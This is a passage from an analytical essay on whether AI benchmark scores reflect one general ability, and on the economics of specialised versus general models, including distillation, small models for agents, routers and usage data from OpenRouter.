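The essay proposes a better test, which is to check whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for still follow the general dimension. ARC-AGI-3 came close to being such a benchmark when it was released, and models that were strong at nearly everything else scored under 1% on it. A result like that favours the contingent world, but when every model scores near zero, the scores vary too little to show whether they follow the general dimension.

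### Krakauer's case that generality is fading

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, makes the main statistical argument that the general dimension is weakening. The data cover 39 models released from 2019 to December 2025. The main comparison uses four benchmarks: MMLU for knowledge, GSM8K for school arithmetic, MATH for contest mathematics and HumanEval for short programs. Krakauer divided the models with scores on all four into four periods and analysed each period separately. The table shows the results beside the share that the simple formula gives for the same average correlation.

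| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Share Krakauer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92.5% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that companies at first all trained larger networks on more data, which improved every skill at once. They then began to diverge, with fine-tuning for code, mixtures of experts, tools and, from September 2024, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. In the last period, a second component appeared that separated difficult reasoning from recall and routine problems. The first component fell from 15 times the size of the second in 2023 and early 2024 to 1.8 times.

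The argument is plausible, and the change is in the direction critics of general models would predict. But the argument's most striking number is also its weakest, because it comes from only four models. Krakauer tested the previous period, which had seven models, by shuffling the scores to destroy any real pattern. The first component's share still reached 64% one time in twenty. With four models, chance produces a share that high much more often. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for this test and that the second component remains unconfirmed. Where the test was possible, Krakauer never found a second component larger than chance would produce.

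The timing also fits poorly with an explanation that depends on reasoning models, because the first component had already dropped from 92% to 80% before they arrived. When Krakauer pooled the models instead of separating the periods, the first component stayed above 90% throughout, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. Pooling hides recent change because the large gap between old and new models dominates the result, so the pooled figure overstates the general dimension, while the four-model figure may understate it.

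The better comparison adds GPQA Diamond to the four benchmarks and leaves out the last period. The first component explains 92% of the variance among seven models from 2023 and early 2024, but 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer argues that release dates cannot explain the drop, since each period lasts only months, and concludes that the models had really diverged.

The first component could also have fallen without any divergence, because a general factor describes differences between models and so weakens when they become more alike in general ability. In the calculation above, setting *V* to 9 gives a correlation of 0.90 and, with five benchmarks, a first component of 92%. If the models are only half as spread out in general ability, *V* falls to 2.25, the correlation to 0.69 and the first component to 75%. This is almost exactly the fall that Krakauer found, though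 every model has the same mix of skills as before. Krakauer does not report how much the spread changed between the two periods, so we can't tell how much of the fall this explains.

Saturated benchmarks make the problem worse. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and the best models were approaching the maximum on several tests. When most models score above 90%, the remaining differences come more from luck and faulty questions than from ability, so correlations with other tests drop. Krakauer notes that saturation changes which benchmarks are informative, but still compares the periods on a fixed set. A harder set might have shown a smaller decline. Zhu's twelve benchmarks, most of which are newer and harder, had an average correlation of 0.79 in July 2026, though the models tested covered a wide range of ability.

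Krakauer also removed the first component and examined the leftover scores. Seven of the ten correlations between them were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer takes this as a sign that gains in one skill come at the expense of another. But most of this pattern is an arithmetic result of removing the component. If the first component weights five benchmarks almost equally, each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this forces an average correlation of about −0.25, whatever the models are like.

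After accounting for the general dimension, the remaining differences in GPQA Diamond scores correlated with those in MATH (0.59), and the remaining differences in GSM8K with those in HumanEval (0.53). Models therefore differ in whether they lean towards hard reasoning or routine execution. This difference is small compared with the general dimension, as the second component explained 7% of the variance in the five-benchmark analysis of all the models.

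### How many dimensions there are

The number of dimensions depends heavily on which models and tests researchers include. In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) calculates the effective number of dimensions as *K*² divided by the sum of the squares of the components' variances, where *K* is the number of benchmarks. The result is 1 if one component explains all the variance and *K* if every component explains an equal share. Four benchmarks with a correlation of 0.90 have 1.2 effective dimensions, and four with a correlation of 0.43 have 2.6.

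On a set of twelve benchmarks, Wang found 2.1 dimensions among all 295 models and 4.8 among the stronger half. Two other sets showed the same pattern. The narrower range again explains the rise, since choosing the models with the highest averages removes much of the variation in general ability. On 31 benchmarks that included writing, tool use and tasks with images, the number fell from 7.1 among all 49 models to 5.7 among the stronger half, though that half has fewer models than there are benchmarks.

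The dimensions beyond the first matter when comparing the best models. Wang repeatedly split the twelve benchmarks at random into two sets of six, and in 92% of the trials the model that led on one set did not lead on the other. As the critics say, no single ranking of the leading models holds across tasks. But this would have been true of any group of closely matched models, so it isn't evidence that scores on different tasks used to be more closely correlated.

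Other analyses find more dimensions because they use different counting rules. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found a small number of skill-like factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. According to Zhu, they found eight, using a more generous rule than the comparison with random tables. Zhu's own data would have one factor by that comparison and four by another common criterion.

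Prediction avoids some of this arbitrariness. A second dimension is worth having if it helps to predict scores not used in the analysis. The Rasch model with an added term for particular strengths provides the same test. Zhu applied this test to four benchmarks meant to resemble paid or practical work, including GDPval, in which judges compare models' work on professional tasks, and a benchmark of handling bank customers' requests. Zhu hid each benchmark's scores and predicted them from the other eleven benchmarks. The table shows the share of the variation that each method predicted for models left out of the fitting.

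| Information used | Share predicted |
|---|---|
| Release date and size of the model | 46% |
| First of three extracted factors | 11% |
| Plain average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| All three extracted factors | 81% |

The plain average is also a measure of general ability, and it predicted the work benchmarks well, so the 11% is not proof that general ability has little to do with economic value. The first of the three factors probably did badly because the procedure divided the shared variation among three overlapping factors, so none of them captured all of it.

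Predictions using all three factors were better than those using the average, by a small but statistically reliable margin, and a similar gain appeared on the academic benchmarks. Models therefore have particular strengths, and accounting for them improves predictions a little. The advantage disappeared when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall. Zhu's prediction for each work benchmark could also use scores from the other three. Hiding all four at once, which Zhu did not try, would better show whether academic tests alone can predict performance at work.

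### Abilities that do not appear in the table

The ADeLe Team, researchers who have developed a rival method, raise a deeper objection. Factor analysis finds only abilities in which the models differ. An ability that all of them have, or that none has, adds no variance and so never appears as a factor. Human abilities are stable enough for factor analysis to work across generations of people, but the population of AI models changes every few months, and the factors change with it.

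After finding their single factor, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 three simple tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and has to remember which boxes are empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when this test was shown only in pictures, and 0.99 when the same information was added in words. Human volunteers found pictures no harder than text on this test. Scores on a picture puzzle from the same collection had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though with only ten models this is no more than suggestive. A general factor calculated mostly from text tests does not reveal this kind of weakness.

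The ADeLe Team instead decides on the abilities in advance. It uses 18, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences, and rates how much of each a question demands. A model's results then give a profile across all 18. The team used the profiles of 15 models to predict which questions each would get right, on kinds of task left out of the fitting. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method identified which was which between 73% and 85% of the time. The team says that a single dimension predicts much less well, but it gives no comparable figure for one. None of the models it tested is newer than early 2025.

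All these tables also exclude the systems for which specialisation matters most. Epoch AI includes a model in its index only if it has scores on at least four benchmarks, and it warns that a highly specialised model may rank low despite being very capable in its own field. AlphaFold 3 and WeatherNext have no scores on tests of science questions or programming. Epoch AI's data include a test of understanding videos but none of generating them, and Zhu left out the one benchmark with images because too few models had taken it.

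The general factor is therefore a finding about models that developers meant to be general. It cannot show whether such a model will catch up with AlphaFold, or whether Kling will stay close to Gemini Omni. If a researcher added weather models and chess programs to the table, with a zero in every column but their own, the general factor would shrink even though no model's abilities had changed.

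## What companies build and users choose, and what it costs

A company that wants AI to sort its invoices needs the model with the lowest total cost among those that make few enough mistakes. A ranking of general ability is little help in choosing one.

### When a specialised model pays for itself

Suppose a company can rent a general model for *c*_g per call. Alternatively, it can spend *F* on building and maintaining a specialised model that costs *c*_s per call to run. After *n* calls, the general model has cost *n* · *c*_g and the specialised one *F* + *n* · *c*_s. The specialised model is cheaper once

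*n* > *F* / (*c*_g − *c*_s).

*F* covers the training examples, training, testing and the staff who keep the model working. The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | *F* | *c*_g | *c*_s | Calls needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $60,000 | 2 cents | 0.5 cents | 4 million |
| The company has to rebuild its model for $30,000 | $90,000 | 2 cents | 0.5 cents | 6 million |
| The general model's price halves | $60,000 | 1 cent | 0.5 cents | 12 million |
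| Both | $90,000 | 1 cent | 0.5 cents | 18 million |
| The general model's price falls to 0.5 cents | $60,000 | 0.5 cents | 0.5 cents | never pays |

If the general model's price halves, the saving per call falls from 1.5 cents to 0.5, so a company needs three times as many calls to recover its $60,000. At a million calls a month, recovering the money would take four months at the starting price, or six if the price halved after three months.

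Such price cuts are common. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares GPT-3, which cost $60 per million input tokens in 2020, with GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $1 in July 2026. Luna also beat GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship from eleven weeks earlier, on seven of ten tests of professional and agent work, at a fifth of the price. But it was much worse at recalling details from long documents, scoring 41.3% to GPT-5.5's 81.5%.

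The quality a specialised model has to match rises as new general models are released. *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟* (Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, 2026), a Financial Times column on whether smaller models threaten the big AI companies, gives the example of the legal AI company Harvey. Harvey tuned the Chinese model Kimi 2.6, which then matched frontier models on tests of legal work at an eleventh of the cost. But a few days before Harvey published the result, Anthropic released a new Opus model that retook the lead. The saving remained, so Harvey would need to rebuild only if its customers insisted on the best quality available.

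The investment firm Bridgewater worked with Thinking Machines Lab to tune a Qwen model on its own investors' judgments. Accuracy was below 80% with prompts written by the firm's experts, and the tuned model reached 85% at a fourteenth of the frontier models' cost. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think this lead may last longer because it depends on knowledge that outsiders lack, but they note that the big AI companies now hire professionals to put similar expertise into their own training data. Both cases come from companies with something to sell, and both tuned models started as general models.

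### Failed tasks

The formula counts every call as equally useful. If a share *e* of calls goes wrong and each error costs *h* to fix, the true cost per call is *c* + *e* · *h*. At the starting prices in the table, with errors that cost $2 each to fix, a general model that is wrong 3% of the time has a true cost of 8 cents per call. A specialised model that is wrong 4% of the time costs 8.5 cents and never pays for itself. If it is wrong only 2% of the time, it costs 4.5 cents and pays for itself after about 1.7 million calls. When errors are expensive to fix, one percentage point of accuracy can matter more than the difference in price per call.

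An agent is software in which a language model works through a task in many steps and calls other programs. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports that moving an agent from a small to a large model raised its success rate by 26.7 percentage points and its cost by 2.7 cents per task. Dividing the added cost by the gain in success rate shows that the larger model is worth its price if a failed task costs the company more than about 10 cents.

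List prices are also misleading when models work as agents, since a weak model may need many more steps. *InfraBench* (2026) compared models on 12 tasks in running computer infrastructure, with three attempts at each. Gemini 3.5 Flash has a low list price but cost $193.93, while Claude Fable 5 cost $57.82 and did better. In one attempt, Gemini took 1,630 steps and read roughly 60 million tokens.

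Other tests favour the cheaper models. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), frontier models used only 42% as many tokens as weaker models on the easiest tasks, but still cost two to three times as much per attempt. *Claw-Eval* (2026) measured the cost of each task that a model solved three times out of three, including the cost of the failures, and found that it was $0.31 for Gemini 3 Flash and $2.69 for GPT-5.4. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each and found that the flagship GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per success, at $0.127. When the researchers counted only tasks that a model completed all 20 times, GPT-5.4 was the cheapest and Sol came third. These studies compare general models, but a buyer considering a specialised model can also find out which model costs least only by testing them on its own work.

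### Distillation

The usual way to lower *c*_s is distillation, in which a developer has a large model, the teacher, produce training material for a small one, the student:

1. The developer sends the teacher many typical requests and stores its answers.
2. Software or people check the answers and discard the bad ones.
3. The developer fine-tunes the student to reproduce the remaining answers.
4. The developer tests the student on requests it has not seen, and adds training examples where it fails.

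A developer who rents the teacher usually sees only its text, so the student learns to predict that text token by token. A developer who runs the teacher can also use its probabilities. Suppose the teacher reads a customer's message and gives a probability of 0.7 to "refund", 0.25 to "exchange" and 0.05 to "complaint". Training then minimises

−Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ are the teacher's probabilities and *q*ᵢ the student's. If the student's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is about 0.87. It reaches its minimum, about 0.75, when the two sets match. The student learns from this that the message was somewhat like an exchange request, which the single label "refund" would have hidden.

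The student also learns the teacher's mistakes unless someone removes them in the second step. And the method needs a more capable teacher, so cheap specialised models made this way can take over routine work from general models but still depend on them for their ability.

### The case for small models in agents

Researchers at NVIDIA and elsewhere want companies to do this systematically. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich et al., 2025) defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough for one user. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters met this definition.

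Belcak and colleagues argue that small models suit agents because an agent uses its language model repeatedly for the same few tasks, such as calling a program in a fixed format or summarising a page. Developers often spend weeks writing prompts that confine a general model to these narrow tasks. A small model fine-tuned to produce one format should make fewer formatting mistakes, and Belcak and colleagues estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. They would still use a large model, sparingly, for conversation and difficult reasoning.

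An agent's calls to its model can also serve as training data. Belcak and colleagues suggest that a company record these calls, remove personal information, and have software group them by type. Once it has 10,000 to 100,000 examples, it can fine-tune a small model for each group, using distillation if that helps, and repeat the process as the work changes. They estimate that small models could handle about 60% of the calls in MetaGPT, an agent that imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator and 70% in Cradle. They based these estimates on what each agent uses its model for, and did not test them by replacing any of the calls.

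Belcak and colleagues answer the objection that a large model always understands language better than a small one of the same generation. They reply that a company can fine-tune the small model, and that agents break problems into pieces too simple for deep understanding to matter. The relation-extraction experiments support the first point for tasks with a fixed set of answers and plenty of examples. The second point is weaker, because something has to break the problem up correctly, and in their design a large model often does this.

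Belcak and colleagues concede more on cost. A processor rented for $2 an hour costs $48 a day whether or not anyone uses it. A specialised model running on it costs a tenth of a cent per call if it answers 48,000 calls a day, and 10 cents if it answers 480. The seller of a general model can fill its processors with requests from thousands of customers. Belcak and colleagues accept that the outcome depends on the case, and think that better scheduling software is reducing the specialised model's disadvantage. Having several specialised models share one base model through low-rank adaptation also helps.

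In *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) argues that tasks such as labelling emails and looking for threats on a network are not narrow, because a person with broader experience does them better. He expects companies to use small but very general models whose prices keep dropping, though he offers no measurements. In *Rethinking Scale*, Wang (2026) tested openly available models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and found that giving one model tools struck the best balance between performance and cost. Systems of several cooperating models cost more and gained little. This weakens the case Belcak and colleagues make for building agents from many small experts, though Wang did not test experts fine-tuned for separate jobs.

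NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the argument for small models, which it promotes alongside its own small models and the software for customising them. It also sells the processors that run the largest models, so it gains either way. Belcak and colleagues promised to publish all the critiques they received. NVIDIA's page for them shows one friendly letter, from July 2025, and a note about a backlog. The letter adds the good argument that many banks cannot legally send customer data to an outside model, which makes the price of a frontier model irrelevant to them.

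### Small general models

A small model does not have to be specialised. On 9 November 2026 Meta released Muse Ember, a small general model. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends it for tool calls, programming subtasks, routing, extracting information and reading long documents. Belcak and colleagues wanted specialised models for a similar list of jobs.

Artificial Analysis tests each model on a mixed set of tasks and combines the scores in its Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), Ember scored 36 at $0.14 per task, while Meta's large model, Muse Wonder, scored 44 at $6.95, about fifty times the cost. The two tied at 68.1% on a test of automating office work.

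Ember is weak at recalling facts. It answered 21.1% of the questions on a factual test correctly, against 50.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them. A small network can store fewer facts, so a company that uses Ember for factual work would have to supply the relevant documents.

Four weeks later Meta replaced the first Muse Ember. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the new version scores five points higher and costs $0.08 per task. If a specialised model cost $60,000 to build and maintain and $0.05 per task to run, both invented figures, it would break even with Muse Wonder after about 8,700 tasks, with the first Ember after about 670,000, and with Ember 1.1 after two million.

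A seller of specialised models can therefore make almost any project look profitable by comparing it with the most expensive general model. The right comparison is with the cheapest general model that does the job well enough, which is sometimes one a company can run itself. Willison (2026) reported that in August 2026 the open model Qwen 3.8 27B, with 27 billion parameters, tied with GPT-5.6 Luna on the same index. It was one point behind two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

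### How a router chooses

A company can also keep several models and use a router to pick one for each request. A common kind works as follows:

1. The developer runs every model on several thousand past requests and records which answers were right and what each cost.
2. An encoder, a small network, turns each request into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar lists.
3. When a new request arrives, the router finds the past requests closest to it and takes each model's success rate on them as an estimate, *p*.
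4. It calculates (1 − λ)*p* − λ*c* for each model, where *c* is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1 and λ sets how much cost matters. It sends the request to the model with the highest result.

Suppose a frontier model has *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 1, and a cheap one has *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.1. If λ is 0, the frontier model scores higher. If λ is 0.2, the cheap model scores higher, 0.62 to 0.52. The two models tie at λ = 0.1.

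Researchers judge routers against an oracle, an imaginary router that already knows which models will answer correctly. Kaliaperumal calculated an oracle's performance for six general models on the 14 benchmarks that OpenAI reported for all of them in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 led on repairing software repositories, with 80.0% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 64.6%, while Sol led on command-line work. With the best model's score on each benchmark set to 100, Sol averaged 97.6, so choosing the best model every time gained 2.4 points. Choosing the better of just Sol and Fable 5 on each benchmark gave the same gain.

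The best single model scored within 2.4 points of Kaliaperumal's oracle, which always chose the best model, and both models in the pair were general. Critics of general models can still point to real differences in which model leads. Another router, which chose the cheapest model within one point of the best, reduced the cost by only 5%. The oracle also knew which benchmark each question came from, while a working router has to infer this from the request. The comparison covered only the benchmarks that OpenAI chose to publish.

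### Tests of real routers

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that choose among 13 leading models. The best router was up to 4% more accurate than the best single model, GPT-5, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. Several routers did no better than always using GPT-5. The commercial router from OpenRouter, which resells access to many developers' models, was 24.7% less accurate, though it chose from a different set of models.

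The routing methods also perform similarly. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 of them on five benchmarks, and the top five differed by an average of 0.22 percentage points. Looking up similar past requests, as in the steps above, ranked in the top two on every benchmark. The best routers were still 10 to 30 points below the oracle. Larger encoders, further encoder training and about ten times as many examples added only 1.24 points on average. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and fail on requests that only one or two models can answer.

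*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) reports a similar result for eight small models. The oracle beat the best single model by 9.7 to 30.7 points, and the strongest router recovered 7.5% to 14.4% of that gap.

Part of the gap is probably an illusion. The oracle counts a question as solved if any model gets it right, including by luck. If eight models guess independently among four options, at least one will be right with a probability of

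1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.90.

On the general knowledge test MMLU, the best of Shihab and colleagues' models scored 60.7% and their oracle 91.3%, so guessing could account for much of the difference. To test whether chance had inflated their own gap, Lu and colleagues sampled every answer ten times and took the majority, and 93% of the gap remained. Variation between runs therefore explains little of it, but lucky guesses could still contribute, because a model can repeat the same guess in all ten samples.

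A router's main benefit is therefore usually a modestly lower bill. The best saving in Li and colleagues' tests was 31.7%, while moving from Muse Ember to its successor cut the cost per task by about 43% in four weeks and raised the score.

### Coding models

Programming is the most useful test of whether companies need specialised models, because developers use models for it more than for anything else. In September 2025 OpenAI released a separate coding model, GPT-5-Codex, which it made by further training GPT-5, a general model, for its programming assistant, Codex.

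By late 2026 general models were doing programming work. When Artificial Analysis compared programming assistants in November, it ran GPT-6 Luna in Codex, Claude Haiku 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Muse Ember in Meta's Muse Code, all of which are their companies' ordinary small models. The leaders in Kaliaperumal's programming comparisons, Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are general models too. A developer no longer needs a separate coding model to get the best results, though these comparisons do not prove that the companies have stopped making them.

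Specialisation has moved into the training of general models and the software around them. According to Kaliaperumal, this training explains the differences in which model leads. Moonshot, for example, designed Kimi K3 for long programming tasks, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 for work in the command line. With some assistants, a smaller model can outscore a larger one. In Muse Code, Ember 1.1 scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' index of programming assistants, while the much larger Muse Wonder scored 44 and cost about 95 times as much.

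Separate coding models still exist among small open models, which have less capacity to cover every skill. In Li and colleagues' tests of 20 models with around 7 billion parameters, Qwen-Coder was often the best at programming, but so was Fin-R1, which its developers had trained for finance. A model's label is therefore an uncertain guide to its strengths, even among small models.

### What users of several models choose

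The best public record of what developers use comes from OpenRouter, because customers there can change models by editing one line of code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reconstructed OpenRouter's weekly figures from archived pages. Usage grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Programming accounted for half of the tokens OpenRouter had classified, and technology for a fifth.

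Although customers could switch models easily, they mostly stayed with one at a time. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports, from the platform's account data, that an account's most-used model handled about 79% of its tokens on average. The figure covers each account's whole life, so a customer who moved from one version of Claude to the next would appear to use two models. The share going to one model at any given time was therefore probably higher. But the average gives a hobbyist's account as much weight as a large company's, and it measures tokens rather than spending. A customer may send most tokens to a cheap model while spending most money on an expensive one.

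Users chose mainly general models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), a study of substitution between models on OpenRouter, divides them into three groups: state-of-the-art models, fast and cheap models, and older models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the most input tokens per day, and Gemini 2.0 Flash produced the most output. A customer who used both would be combining a strong general model with a cheap one, as many programmers now do. Kaliaperumal cites one programmer who uses GPT-5.6 Sol to plan a program and Luna to write it.

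OpenRouter's data, however, omit specialised models that a hospital or bank runs on its own processors, as well as AlphaFold and weather models. Large companies also often buy directly from model developers, and the data exclude those purchases. The figures show that developers who rent language models through a shared marketplace prefer general ones, but not how much work companies do elsewhere with specialised models of their own.

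### Forecasts from people with something to sell

Many of the confident claims that companies are abandoning the single model come from firms that advise or supply them. IDC's *The future of AI is model routing* (2025) predicted that companies with a single model would stall and that those with routers would spend less. IDC sells research to technology companies and their customers, and the article ends by promoting IDC's report of predictions for 2026. The article contains no survey or measurements, so its claim that companies are moving away from a single model rests on the judgment of its author, Neil Ward-Dutton.

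The article also wrongly describes mixtures of experts as collections of models for separate tasks behind one front end, when the experts are parts of a single network. IDC may have been thinking of products with a router inside, such as GPT-5, which passed requests to different OpenAI models. That changed how companies sell AI, but the models behind the router were general.

People often cite surveys as evidence on questions the surveys didn't cover. Belcak and colleagues begin with a figure from Cloudera that more than half of large companies use AI agents. The figure doesn't show which models those agents run on, and Cloudera sells data software to these companies.

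Mills reports that Calix, the broadband supplier whose product chief compared specialised models to trained mechanics, has published a language model for communications work, which others can test, and plans narrower ones, called Calix Gems, for 2027. Calix argues that because the data about a faulty router are already in the customer's home, a small model nearby can diagnose the fault without sending them to a distant data centre. It gave no figures comparing its model's accuracy or cost with those of a cheap general one.
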